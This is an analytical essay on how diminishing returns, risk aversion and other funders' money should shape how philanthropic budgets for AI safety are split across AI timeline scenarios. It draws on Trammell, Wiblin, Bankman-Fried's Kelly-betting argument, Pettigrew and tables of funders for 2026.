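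After FTX collapsed that November, *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* (Wiblin, 2022) took back the claim that the billion-dollar gamble was "totally rational". Wiblin still thought that the value of each extra dollar falls more slowly in giving than in personal spending, but he would lean towards a sure $1 billion over a 10% chance of $15 billion. His reason was that a foundation with $15 billion would multiply the money going to the neglected problems he cares about by between two and five, and its last grant would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as its first. He would still take a 10% chance of $15 million over a sure $1 million.

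Replying to Wiblin, Misha Yagudin said he would probably gamble with the billions too. He argued that refusing makes sense only if an extra $15 billion would cut the value of the last dollar by very roughly a factor of three, and he thought donors could find ways to spend the money at close to the current value per dollar.

The disagreement is about curvature and how much money other donors already have for the same causes. If they have $20 billion, Yagudin's figure after the FTX collapse, the gamble is better at any curvature below about 1.55. If they have only $3.75 billion, so that the windfall would multiply the total by five, the gamble is better only at curvatures below about 0.5. A logarithmic donor, whose curvature is 1, would gamble in the first case and take the sure $1 billion in the second.

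### Choosing among causes

A funder who supports a single cause has to fund less valuable projects as the budget grows. If the funder can move to another cause when the first becomes crowded, the value of extra money falls more slowly, which is a reason to take more financial risk. In *Against much financial risk tolerance*, the economist Philip Trammell rejects most arguments for bold philanthropic investing, but he thinks this one is solid.

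His model has many equally important causes that differ only in how much money others already give them. The funder tops up the least-funded cause until it matches the next, then tops up both until they match the third, and so on. If existing funding rises linearly from the least-funded cause, the funder's overall curvature is half the curvature within each cause. Doubling the budget raises funding in the supported causes by only 41%, because much of the extra money goes to causes the funder previously gave nothing. With logarithmic value in each cause, the value of the last dollar then falls by 29% instead of 50%.

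This holds only if the causes differ. If the funder supports a thousand identical destitute households, doubling the budget doubles what each household gets, so the funder's utility has the same curvature as a single household's.

Peter Favaloro, who worked on these questions at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), replied to Trammell that the same flattening happens within a single cause. A charity that gives cash to poor households can start in a very poor region where delivery is cheap, then expand to regions that are slightly better off or harder to reach. So even if each household's benefit is logarithmic in the cash it receives, the charity's returns can have a curvature well below 1.

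When a funder supports several causes, the one with the lowest curvature has a large influence on the funder's overall curvature. Suppose 80% of the budget goes to AI safety, with a curvature of 2, and 20% to global health, with a curvature of 0.375. If the budget grows a little, more than half of the extra money should go to global health, and the funder's overall curvature is only about 1.07.

Having a variety of causes to fund matters for investments, because the funder learns how rich they are before choosing the grants. It helps much less with timeline bets. Money committed to work that is useful only if AI research is automated by the end of 2027 can't move to bed nets when that work becomes crowded, so the only variety that helps is among projects useful in that scenario.

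### Trammell's replies

People who think twice as much money does twice as much good are usually imagining one donor's gift while everything else stays the same. Trammell argues that the curvature that matters is that of the value function for all spending on the goal, including spending by governments and, in global health, by poor people themselves. A small donor's gift covers such a short stretch of this curve that it looks straight. Whether the donor can therefore ignore the curvature depends on how other people's money moves, which is covered in the next section.

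Another argument for low curvature is that an individual who loses everything may starve, while the world would only go without a philanthropist's extra spending. A philanthropist's value function may therefore level off at a tolerable floor as spending approaches zero. Functions with a curvature below 1 have such a floor, while those with a curvature of 1 or more fall without limit. Trammell replies that individuals in rich countries also have a floor, because they can live on social assistance, yet they behave as if their curvature were above 1 over the range of wealth they care about. A floor is therefore weak evidence about the shape of the curve above it.

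He prefers to start from the risk aversion of ordinary households, arguing that a philanthropist who provides for a typical poor household should be about as cautious as that household. He calls this weak evidence, and a reader objected that donors are mostly trying to help as many households as possible, not a fixed number.

Households' risk aversion is also hard to estimate. A typical investor holds about 60% in stocks. If stocks return 5 percentage points more than bonds with a volatility of 14%, Merton's formula implies a curvature of 4.25, but with a volatility of 20% it implies only 2.1. People's saving habits suggest a curvature only moderately above 1, and economists have argued for decades about how to reconcile that with their investments.

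One proposed explanation is that changing one's level of spending is disruptive in itself, and this applies to grants too. An organisation that loses its funding has to move offices and lay off staff, who then need time to find other useful work. Wiblin similarly argues that if a foundation gambles away its endowment after people have built careers around it, the result can be worse than if the foundation had never existed. A risk-neutral funder who moves the whole budget to another scenario whenever the credences shift by a few points would cause this disruption repeatedly.

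### Are returns to research logarithmic?

Many funders treat η = 1 as the natural default. Samuelson showed that Kelly's growth argument doesn't justify this. Cotton-Barratt gives a better reason, which is that when nobody knows how much it would cost to solve a research problem, each doubling of spending is about equally likely to solve it.

Trammell objects that this assumes the conclusion, because the curvature depends on the choice to spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of the cost. An even spread over the cost itself gives a curvature of 0, because each extra dollar adds the same chance of success. An even spread over the square root of the cost gives 0.5, and an even spread over one divided by the cost gives 2.

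A realistic guess about the cost usually has a peak, because people are rarely ignorant enough to justify an even spread over orders of magnitude. Suppose the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Then the curvature is exactly 1 when spending equals the median guess for the cost, about 0.57 when spending is a tenth of the median, and about 1.43 when spending is ten times the median. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the last two figures become 0.89 and 1.11. So the logarithmic rule is a fair approximation for someone who is very unsure how hard the problem is, but someone who thinks the field has spent only a small fraction of what it needs should use a lower curvature.

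Even if research output is logarithmic in spending, the good it does may not be proportional to the output, and Trammell sees no particular reason to believe that it is. Suppose making AI safe requires solving two independent problems, and the chance of solving each is logarithmic in spending. The chance of solving both is the product of the two chances, and if the funder has spent 20 times the minimum useful sum on each, the curvature is 0.67. If solving either problem would be enough, the curvature is above 1.

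Christiano gives a different argument for logarithmic value. He suggests that a group's influence in the long run depends on its share of the world's wealth, so a dollar matters less in proportion as the world gets richer. An investor who wants the highest expected share should then act roughly as if value were logarithmic. This argument assumes that influence is proportional to the share, which Trammell doubts would be true if groups can make deals. He imagines a group that wants to fill the universe with computer simulations of bliss, and a billionaire who wants to fill it with monuments to himself. They could agree on blissful simulations of the billionaire, which would give both of them nearly everything they want. In that case, a group gains the most influence from its first slice of the world's wealth, which lets it bargain, and less from later slices, so the investor should be more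 cautious than a logarithmic one.

None of this shows that the true curvature is below 1 either. Trammell points out that Christiano and Tomasik stated their low figures without arguing for them, and he doesn't share their intuition.

### What the estimates measure

The best-known estimate of curvature for global health is 0.375, from Berger and Favaloro. They fitted curves of constant curvature to projections by the charity evaluator GiveWell of how much good it could do at different budgets. At 0.375, doubling the budget lowers the value of the last dollar by about 23%. Berger and Favaloro were quite uncertain about GiveWell's projections and did not want to defend them independently.

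The curvature estimate has affected real budgets. When a funder's assets rise or fall, causes with low curvature should absorb most of the change. Berger and Favaloro (2022) therefore said in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022* that GiveWell's allocation should respond more than proportionally to such changes, and that causes with more steeply diminishing returns should respond less. If the funder's bar for grants rises by 10%, spending falls by 22% in a cause with a curvature of 0.375 and by 9% in one with logarithmic returns.

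Dickens made a very rough estimate for the same cause and got a curvature of at least 1 and perhaps above 3. Berger and Favaloro's figure applies when one funder spends more and nothing else changes, whereas Dickens's applies when the rest of the economy changes too, so that governments and poor families also have more to spend in good times.

Trammell thinks investment decisions should depend on the broader kind of curvature, and that 0.375 probably understates it considerably. Favaloro agrees that the two kinds differ but doubts that the correction would bring the figure above 1. He points out that poor people in rural Africa live largely on crops they grow themselves, government services and foreign aid, which don't swing much with the stock market from year to year. He thinks Trammell may be right over several decades, but a foundation that spends 7% of its assets a year will have spent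 about three-quarters of today's money within twenty years.

Grantmakers can also roughly estimate their curvature, η, from their own list of applicants. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a forum post, connects constant curvature with a common pattern in which a few opportunities are far better than the rest. If a funder whose list fits this pattern halves the minimum good per dollar that it accepts, the amount it can spend grows by a factor of 2^(1/η). If that amount doubles, η is 1; if it grows about sixfold, η is 0.375; and if it grows by only 41%, η is 2. The post also notes that Open Philanthropy later described its returns to grantmaking as "logarithmic by default", and suggests that this may be mostly for convenience.

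Trammell knew of no good public estimate for AI safety, and none seems to have appeared since. The closest recent work is about how much to spend in total. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) summarises a paper in which the Stanford economist Charles Jones puts the worthwhile level of US spending at 1–8% of GDP a year. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones can't give an exact number.

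The right level of spending and the curvature of returns are different quantities, but combining them is a useful check. Suppose the right level is a thousand times the current one, and an extra dollar at the right level buys a dollar's worth of benefit. Then an extra dollar today buys about $32 of benefit if the curvature is 0.5, $1,000 if it is 1 and $1 million if it is 2. Someone who accepts Jones's level and believes that returns diminish steeply must also believe that today's grants are extraordinarily good.

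### The evidence on AI safety

Many people who work on these issues think the value of extra money falls quickly, at least within any given year, so that the second $100 million of AI safety research buys much less than the first. But this is mostly an impression, and returns seem to diminish faster in the short run. A funder who has found one good way to spend $1 million would waste a second million if they had to spend it tomorrow, but with a year to look for projects, the second million might do almost as well.

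This suggests a higher curvature for the short scenario than for the long one. Grantmakers who have until 2045 can recruit founders and wait for new organisations to grow, while money for 2027 has to go mostly to people who already do the work. The funder should therefore adjust the short scenario's budget less when their credence in it changes. If the value of money elsewhere stays the same, doubling that credence doubles the budget at a curvature of 1 but raises it by only 41% at a curvature of 2.

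*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how fast donors should spend, using a single funder who buys research and influence over AI developers. It assumes that doubling a year's spending on research yields 1.23 times as much new research, and that doubling it on influence yields 1.15 times as much new influence. These figures correspond to curvatures of 0.7 and 0.8, with ranges of 0.4–0.9 for research and 0.5–0.9 for influence. The inputs are guesses, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each but sometimes no more.

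The chance that advanced AI goes well is then an S-shaped function of research and influence, so the returns to the whole budget have a different shape from the returns to each part. Cook and Corlouer report this chance for several starting sums, with later success discounted slightly. The last column of the table shows how much each doubling of the starting sum adds between one row and the next.

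| Starting money | Discounted chance of success | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| $0.4 billion | 9% | – |
| $2 billion | 22% | 5.5 points |
| $4 billion | 32% | 9.8 points |
| $6 billion | 39% | 11.8 points |
| $40 billion | 67% | 10.3 points |

If value were logarithmic, each doubling of the field's money would add the same amount. Here the gains per doubling grow until about $6 billion, so the curvature is below 1 for a field with little money and close to 1 for a richer one. The shape depends mostly on the assumed S-curve. If safety is so hard that the field would stay at the bottom of the S even with all the available money, each extra dollar does more good than the one before it, and the funder should concentrate the budget rather than spread it.

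Trammell offers a simpler model, which shows that theory can settle little. Each unit of spending buys an independent safeguard, and catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. If the safeguards are equally reliable, each one cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. If b is the risk without any spending and q is the share of the risk that remains after each unit, the chance of survival after x units is 1 − b·qˣ, and the curvature is −x·ln q. The curvature is zero when the field has no money and rises without limit as spending grows.

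The curvature in this model is also the natural logarithm of the factor by which spending has cut the risk. If everyone's spending so far has cut the risk by 10%, the curvature is about 0.1 and the funder should be almost risk-neutral. The curvature is 0.7 if spending has cut the risk by 50%, and 2.3 if it has cut the risk by 90%. One reader called the model totally unrealistic, and Trammell replied that it only illustrates how the answer could go either way. Its most doubtful assumption is that all safeguards are equally good. Real funders buy the best ones first, which would raise the curvature at every level of spending. Still, the model gives a reason to doubt anyone who believes both that money has barely reduced the risk so far and that the value of more money is already falling steeply.

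In 2026 grantmakers' time may limit the field more than money does. Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion to AI work that year on behalf of its main funder, and said in May that each new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. It also said that when it hires one person fewer, the millions that person would have directed usually sit in an account for another year. If that is right, extra money does very little good in the short run once every grantmaker is busy, and the value function bends sharply at that point.

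A reader replied that he could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Coefficient Giving answered that such groups may want money from other sources, may have uses for it that fall below its funding bar, or may be waiting for a review. So some of the shortage depends on how high the bar is, and a funder with a lower bar could spend more without hiring anyone.

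Coefficient Giving estimates that a new grantmaker could give away the $100 million in this example in one to three years. But the shortage of grantmakers still strengthens the case for a higher curvature in the short scenario, where there is little time to hire and train them.

A curvature of around 1 seems a reasonable working value for AI safety, and a higher one for the short scenario. The arguments for going lower and higher are about equally strong, and curvatures between 0.5 and 2 give fairly similar budget splits, though the logarithmic default has no special justification.

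### Uncertainty about the curvature itself

Some people argue that a funder who doesn't know η should lean towards low values. If η is high, extra money will do little good once the field is rich, so mistakes matter little. If η is low, a cautious funder gives up a lot of value. Trammell accepts this for a field that will be richer than it is now, but if the field will be poorer, the argument favours high values instead.

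Suppose a funder thinks η is equally likely to be 0.5 (the flat case) or 2 (the steep case), and is confident about how much good a dollar does at today's level of spending. If spending on a scenario will be four times today's level, a dollar will do half as much good as now in the flat case and only a sixteenth as much in the steep case. The flat case then counts eight times as much as the steep case, and the funder should act as if η were about 0.67. If spending falls to a quarter of today's level, a dollar will do twice as much good as now in the flat case and 16 times as much in the steep case, and the funder should act as if η were about 1.83.

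AI safety funders probably expect more money, so for now this consideration favours the lower values. A crash in AI stocks could reverse it.

Uncertainty about which projects are good can also push a funder either towards or away from risk neutrality. If the funder can't tell the projects apart, they all have the same expected value, so extra money always seems equally valuable and the funder is in effect risk-neutral. But suppose half the projects do good, half do harm, and some are much easier to judge than others. The funder then starts with the projects that are clearly good and moves on to ones that seem barely more likely to do good than harm, so the expected value of extra money falls towards zero even if all the good projects are equally good. AI safety looks more like the second case, since some of its projects could speed up the dangerous developments they aim to prevent.

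### Risk to money and risk to the world

A funder can believe that money loses value quickly and still want to maximise the expected amount of good. Moral risk aversion is different because it means preferring a surer amount of good to a larger expected amount.

The economist Tyler Cowen once asked Bankman-Fried about a game in which each round has a 51% chance of doubling the number of Earths and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried was willing to play repeatedly, as long as the new Earths were certain to be real and the number of rounds was finite. After ten rounds, there is a 1 in 840 chance of having 1,024 Earths and otherwise nothing is left, so the average is about 1.2 Earths.

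Financial caution gives no reason to refuse this kind of bet, because the prize isn't money, which might run out of good uses. Trammell notes that his case for cautious investing is compatible with accepting such a bet. People who refuse need another reason. They might think that a second Earth adds less value than the first, that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone else's lives, or that the rule of maximising expected value is wrong.

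The philosopher Richard Pettigrew takes the last of these routes in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022). His example is a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one reserve she will certainly see 49 new species. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, but choosing the first seems perfectly reasonable. Diminishing returns can't explain that choice, because she would enjoy the hundredth species as much as the first.

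He adopts the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which gives extra weight to worse outcomes. A choice with two outcomes is worth the value of the worse one plus R(p) times the improvement the better one would bring, where p is the chance of the better one. If R(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. If R(p) = p^1.5, the 50% chance of 100 species is worth only about 35 species, and Cowen's bet is worth 0.73 of an Earth, so a person with this attitude declines it. Even an exponent of 1.03 is enough to make someone decline.

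Alarmingly, the theory can favour making human extinction more likely over trying to prevent it. Pettigrew considers four futures: a very long and happy one, a mediocre one, extinction within a century, and a very long and miserable one. A donation that makes extinction less likely mainly raises the chance of the good futures, but it also slightly raises the chance of the miserable one. In his example, it adds three times as much probability to the long happy future as to the long miserable one, and expected value clearly favours donating. With an exponent above 1.5, however, the theory ranks the donation below doing nothing, and it ranks a donation that makes a painless extinction more likely above both.

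On Pettigrew's figures, the donation to prevent extinction becomes worse than doing nothing at an exponent of about 1.08, which is a very mild aversion to risk. The result depends heavily on two of his guesses. One is that preventing extinction adds a third as much probability to the worst future as to the best. The other is that the best future has only a one in a million chance, which matters because this kind of risk aversion heavily discounts very unlikely gains. He acknowledges that many people would take the conclusion as proof that the theory is wrong.

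Pettigrew also argues that donors shouldn't rely on their own attitude to risk. Suppose the leader of eight roped climbers has to decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five of the eight would take the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because people who choose for others when serious harm is possible should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. On that view, a funder who is personally happy to gamble may have no right to do so with everyone's future.

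A funder with $100 million can shift the chances of these futures only slightly. For such small shifts, the moral value of a grant is proportional to the shift it causes, whatever the funder's attitude to risks to the world. Moral risk aversion therefore changes the stakes weights but not η. It gives no reason to spread the budget more evenly across dates, but it does favour grants that make the worst futures less likely. Pettigrew's example of such a future is one where a small oligarchy enslaves nearly everyone else, so a morally risk-averse funder would put more of each scenario's budget into preventing AI-enabled coups.

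## How other funders' money changes the size of a bet

Small donors barely change the total spending on a goal, so they may seem able to ignore curvature and bet almost risk-neutrally. Sam Bankman-Fried made the best-known version of this argument in a Twitter thread about Kelly betting, written before FTX collapsed.

### A coin flip against a backdrop of trillions

Bankman-Fried began with a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and pays even money. For someone with $100,000, the Kelly stake is $50,000. He then described a bet that wins 10% of the time but pays 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly stake here is about $10,000, because the Kelly fraction can never be larger than the chance of winning. He said he would stake about $50,000.

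His reason was that he was going to donate the money. He estimated that preventing every malaria death would cost about $2 billion a year, and other diseases, global warming and animal welfare bring the total cost into the trillions. If a donor's money is added to a trillion dollars, the logarithm of the combined sum is almost a straight line over any amount the donor could give.

The mathematics is right, but a trillion dollars is the wrong baseline, because the value of an extra dollar depends on how much people already spend on the goal, not on how much reaching it would cost. Suppose a problem would cost $1 trillion to solve, but other donors spend only $50,000 on it. A donor with $100,000 would then provide two-thirds of the money. If value is logarithmic in total spending, losing that $100,000 would triple the value of the next dollar.

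Write W for the donor's money and T for the money of everyone else who funds the same goal. A win or a loss changes the total T + W exactly as it would change the bankroll of a Kelly bettor who owned all of it. The donor should therefore stake the Kelly fraction of T + W, or everything if that comes to more than W. As a share of the donor's own money, the stake is

Kelly fraction ÷ the donor's share of the pool

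On the 10% bet, a donor with $100,000 should stake all of it once other donors have about $900,000, so Bankman-Fried's argument didn't need to appeal to the trillions. He held half back because someone who loses everything can never bet again. Holding money back makes sense if good opportunities that need only a little money will come up later.

By the same formula, a rich donor should stake a much smaller share of his money than a small donor. *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism*, a forum post, quotes SBF's 80,000 Hours interview from when his fortune was about $20 billion. He argued, again from the size of the world's problems, that donors could spend at least $100 billion before they risked running out of good uses for it. If other donors with similar aims also had $20 billion, he owned half the combined pool. On the coin that lands heads 60% of the time,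 he should then have staked 40% of his money, which is twice the Kelly fraction but far less than all of it.

He also told Stanford students that if they thought their plan for earning money to donate had more than a 30% chance of working, they almost certainly weren't being ambitious enough. This advice suits a student much better than it suited him, because a student's donations will be a tiny part of any pool.

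### The donor's luck has to be independent

All this assumes that the other donors' money stays the same whether the donor's bet wins or loses. Philip Trammell gives an example of what goes wrong when it doesn't. A billionaire who wants 60% of his fortune in stocks divides it among 1,000 managers, who get $1 million each. If 999 of them put 60% in stocks, the last should do the same. Although her $1 million is a small part of the fortune, she shouldn't put it all in stocks, because her stocks will crash on the same day as everyone else's.

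Ten donors with $10 million each should all stake about 99% of their money if each can bet on a separate coin with a 60% chance of winning, because the chance that all ten lose is about one in 9,500. If they are all betting on the same coin, each should stake 20%. Staking everything on it would carry a 40% chance of losing the whole pool.

Timeline bets are like the single coin, because every short-timeline grant depends on the same date. Being small is therefore no reason for a donor to be risk-neutral about the date. But each grant also carries its own risks, such as a founder who manages poorly or a research idea that leads nowhere. A small donor can be close to risk-neutral about those, which is a reason to back long shots that a dominant funder would find too risky.

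### Filling the gaps

A small donor should still usually put everything on one scenario, but which one depends on where everyone else's money is. Write T(s) for what other funders spend on scenario s. With logarithmic value, the funder now maximises

Σ p(s)·v(s)·ln(T(s) + a(s))

An extra dollar for scenario s is worth p(s)·v(s)/(T(s) + a(s)). The funder gives to the scenario where this value is highest until it falls to the next highest, then funds both, and so on. Every scenario the funder gives to ends up with a total proportional to its credence times its stakes weight. Scenarios that already have more than that share from other funders get nothing.

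Suppose the short, medium and long scenarios have credences of 25%, 45% and 30% and stakes weights of 2, 1 and 1, and other funders spend $600 million, $300 million and $100 million on them, respectively. These spending figures are made up. Per extra million dollars, the scenarios score 0.5/600, 0.45/300 and 0.3/100, so the first dollar is worth twice as much in the long scenario as in the medium one and 3.6 times as much as in the short one.

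A funder with $10 million gives it all to the long scenario. The funder in the running example does the same, although a sole funder should split the money 40/36/24 between the short, medium and long scenarios. This is because it takes $100 million to bring the long scenario level with the medium one, relative to their shares of that split. The next $400 million goes 60/40 to the medium and long scenarios. A funder with $500 million therefore gives $240 million to the medium scenario and $260 million to the long one. This brings the totals for the three scenarios to $600 million, $540 million and $360 million, which matches the 40/36/24 split, and any further money should follow the same split.

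The table also shows the best gifts if the other funders' amounts were swapped, with $100 million for the short scenario and $600 million for the long one.

| Funder's budget | Gifts (short/medium/long) if others spend $600M/$300M/$100M | Gifts if others spend $100M/$300M/$600M |
|---|---|---|
| $10M | 0/0/10 | 10/0/0 |
| $100M | 0/0/100 | 100/0/0 |
| $500M | 0/240/260 | 374/126/0 |
| $1 billion | 200/420/380 | 637/363/0 |

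So if two small donors disagree only about where the other money is, one may fund the short scenario while the other funds the long one. The exact curvature matters much less. With $600 million already on the short scenario, the $10 million donor chooses the long one at any curvature above about 0.37, the medium one between 0.15 and 0.37, and the short one only below 0.15.

A donor who fills gaps left by other funders may still bet the same way they do. For example, a donor with credences of 50%, 35% and 15%, closer to the newest forecasts, would give to the short scenario even after others had put $600 million there.

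Other people's grants should also count in every scenario where they are useful. If short-timeline grants are 20% as effective in the other two scenarios, the long scenario in effect already has $220 million instead of $100 million. The next dollar is still worth the most there, but only 1.6 times as much as in the short scenario.

### When everyone fills the same gap

Suppose that fifty donors with $10 million each see the same figures on the same day, and each correctly works out that the long scenario is the best place for $10 million. Together they give it $500 million. The totals are now $600 million, $300 million and $600 million. The long scenario, which had the least funding, is now far above its target of $360 million, and the medium scenario gets nothing when it should have got $240 million. By the logarithmic measure, this is as bad as losing about 9% of the whole pool, or nearly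 $130 million.

Each donor made the right choice for a donor acting alone. They could avoid the overshoot by taking turns, by pooling their money, or by each giving 48% to the medium scenario and 52% to the long one, as a single $500 million funder would.

Taking turns works only if donors can see one another's gifts in time, and often they can't. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated list of the field's funders, notes that Coefficient Giving's public database omits a $160 million grant that Coefficient announced in July. The bulletin also found no published list of the AI resilience grants that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising in June.

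A dominant funder that follows the rule causes a different problem for small donors, because it can offset their choices. Suppose it already funds all three scenarios and shares the small donor's views. If the donor gives $10 million to the long scenario, the big funder can give $10 million less there and spread that money across all three. The field then ends up with $4 million more for the short scenario, $3.6 million for the medium and $2.4 million for the long, whichever scenario the donor chose. The donor's choice matters only if the big funder doesn't adjust or their views differ.

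Real funders don't adjust so neatly. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any one source, so a dollar from someone else can let Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main funder, add about another dollar. Good Ventures also chooses not to fund some good projects, such as some conservative policy groups. For these reasons, Coefficient Giving thinks it can usually point outside donors to grants that are 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. It was trying to recruit donors, so it is sensible to discount that estimate somewhat. But a factor of 2–5 is as large as the differences between scenarios in the example, so a small donor may gain as much from funding what the dominant funder can't or won't fund as from picking the right date.

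Small funders can also be right when the big one is wrong. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to see that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety research, and says it was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already funding some of it. The forum post *two coefficient givings beat one twice as big* argues that a dominant funder decides which causes and organisations get evaluated, and that smaller funders tend to follow its assessments. If the dominant funder has its timelines wrong, much of the field will share the mistake, and few independent donors will be left to fill the gap.

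### Who has the money in 2026

Coefficient Giving is still by far the largest funder, though its share is falling. These are the largest entries in Manifund's table from 1 November.

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
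| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |

With the smaller funders included, the columns add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, so Coefficient Giving's share drops from roughly 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. Both shares are rough, since Manifund describes many of its figures as best guesses and warns that some money appears in more than one row. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate, and without it Coefficient Giving's 2026 share is 62%. Another rough count, which defines AI safety more narrowly, puts the total at $1.6 billion and Coefficient Giving's share at 75%.

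The field's funding is also more concentrated than it looks from a list of organisations. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round this year. He also helps fund Lightcone Commons, a new joint fund that expects to give out about $45 million in its first round.

On these figures, a funder with $100 million has about 5% of a year's spending and can ignore most of the risk that a particular grant fails, but Coefficient Giving can't. If its share is 54% and value is logarithmic, it should stake a little under twice the Kelly fraction on an independent bet. In splitting money across dates, it should behave much more like the sole funder in the basic split, because its own grants make up most of the total in every scenario.

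Giving from the new AI fortunes could be much larger than all of these figures. Semafor reports that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets, or about $40 billion of giving a year if the owners spent a tenth annually. Less than 5% of that annual giving would exceed all the funding Manifund expects for AI safety in 2026. However, the estimate covers all causes, and only Anthropic has listed so far.

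David Callahan, who edits the website Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich often give modestly or not at all in the early years, partly because they are busy. The same article suggests that groups campaigning to stop AI development, such as PauseAI, are unlikely to get much of the money. A donor who thinks such groups are valuable should expect them to remain short of funding, however much money arrives.

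### Does the field already lean towards short timelines?

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord suspects that the people already working on AI risk are betting on short timelines, because he sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. He isn't sure, since it is hard to know the full portfolio.

Pleas for more spending on work aimed at short timelines are weak evidence of how much funders already spend on it. People ask for what they think is missing, so there could be just as many pleas when this work is underfunded as when it is overfunded.

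Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, gives a mixed account of how far short timelines drive its spending. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that Claire Zabel set up a team last year to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The other AI teams are organised by theme and hedge across timelines. The head of this work, whose own timelines have shortened, still thinks most of it is worth doing if timelines are long. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It gives two reasons for speeding up: transformative AI may come soon, and organisations need time to hire and plan before the new donors arrive. The second is a good reason to give early even on long timelines.

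Some other funders' grants clearly suit longer timelines. Astralis funds AI safety capacity in Asia, including China, the kind of grant this report uses as its example for long scenarios. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made over a thousand small grants, many of them to help people change careers.

Nobody seems to have measured how other funders' money is split across AI timelines. Manifund sorts the money by funder, and someone sorted the organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund backed in 2025 by cause. Sorting grants by timeline would be possible, though difficult because one grant can help in several scenarios. Coefficient Giving could publish how much its short-timelines team recommends. The few dozen largest grants probably cover most of the field's spending, so someone could ask each of those grantees how useful their work would be if AI research were automated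 in 2027, 2035 or 2045.

The opposing argument is that short-timeline work is neglected because there is so little time for anyone to fund it. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project, made a similar point about Anthropic's donors in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025). He imagines a charity that will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year, and a donor with $200,000. Giving half each year would bring the totals to $1.1 million and $10.1 million. Moving the second $100,000 to this year would add 9% to this year's total and take 1% from next year's.

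Kaufman's forecast has held up well so far. Anthropic listed in November 2026, and he had cited a median date of June 2027. One reader had put the chance of a listing by the end of 2028 at 30%.

Donors can add money to the long scenario until 2045, but to the short scenario only until the end of 2027. The $600 million, $300 million and $100 million in the example should therefore include money that hasn't arrived yet. Fairly small later donations can change which scenario should get the next dollar. If later donors add more than $260 million to the long scenario, or about $14 million a year from 2028 to 2045, an extra dollar does more good in the short one. For the medium scenario, the threshold is $240 million, or $30 million a year from 2028 to 2035. Even if the short scenario gets another $1 billion during 2027, later donations of about $48 million a year to the long scenario are enough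 to make an extra dollar do more good in the short one.

Donors will very probably give more than that, so a small donor could accept Ord's suspicion and still fund short-timeline work. This argument is weakest where it assumes that money given in 2035 can replace money given now. For most research it probably can, and may do better, because researchers will know more by then. It can't replace money for the slowest work, such as student outreach or building a research community in China. Ord's point applies to this work, and he thinks the field underrates projects that need five or more years to produce results. He also accepts that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and says that for some work this matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

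For these slow projects, a donor should compare the need with what others are spending on them today and ignore most of the money expected later. If the field does favor short timelines, these projects could be the best use of a small donor's money. Donors who will be rich in 2030 can fund the other long-timeline grants then.

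## When doubt about the probabilities should shrink a bet

For a single round of grants, the best split depends on the funder's average credence, and the spread of opinion behind that average makes no difference. So the funder has little reason to bet less on the short scenario just because the 25% credence in it is shaky.

### Why one bet depends only on the average

Suppose the funder trusts two forecasting models equally. One puts the chance of the short scenario at 10% and the other puts it at 60%. Write a for the share of the budget that goes to the short scenario, with the rest going to later dates. If value is logarithmic and the stakes weights are equal, the expected good is

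0.5 × [0.1·ln a + 0.9·ln(1 − a)] + 0.5 × [0.6·ln a + 0.4·ln(1 − a)] = 0.35·ln a + 0.65·ln(1 − a)

A funder who was certain that the chance is 35% would have the same right-hand side, so both funders should allocate 35% to the short scenario, with no further discount for uncertainty about the probability. The models' probabilities can be averaged under a utility function of any curvature, not just a logarithmic one, because each probability only multiplies the value of an outcome.

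The table shows how much worse a funder does with each split than if they knew which model was right. Each loss is expressed as the share of the budget that would be equally bad to lose.

| Share for the short scenario | Loss if the 10% model is right | Loss if the 60% model is right | Loss if each is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 53% | 31% |
| 20% | 4% | 32% | 19% |
| 35% | 15% | 12% | 14% |
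| 60% | 42% | 0% | 24% |

Even with the best split, not knowing which model is right is as bad as losing 14% of the budget. Betting less on the short scenario doesn't reduce this loss, and cutting its share to 20% raises it to 19%. For a funder with $100 million, learning which model is right before making any grants would be worth up to $14 million.

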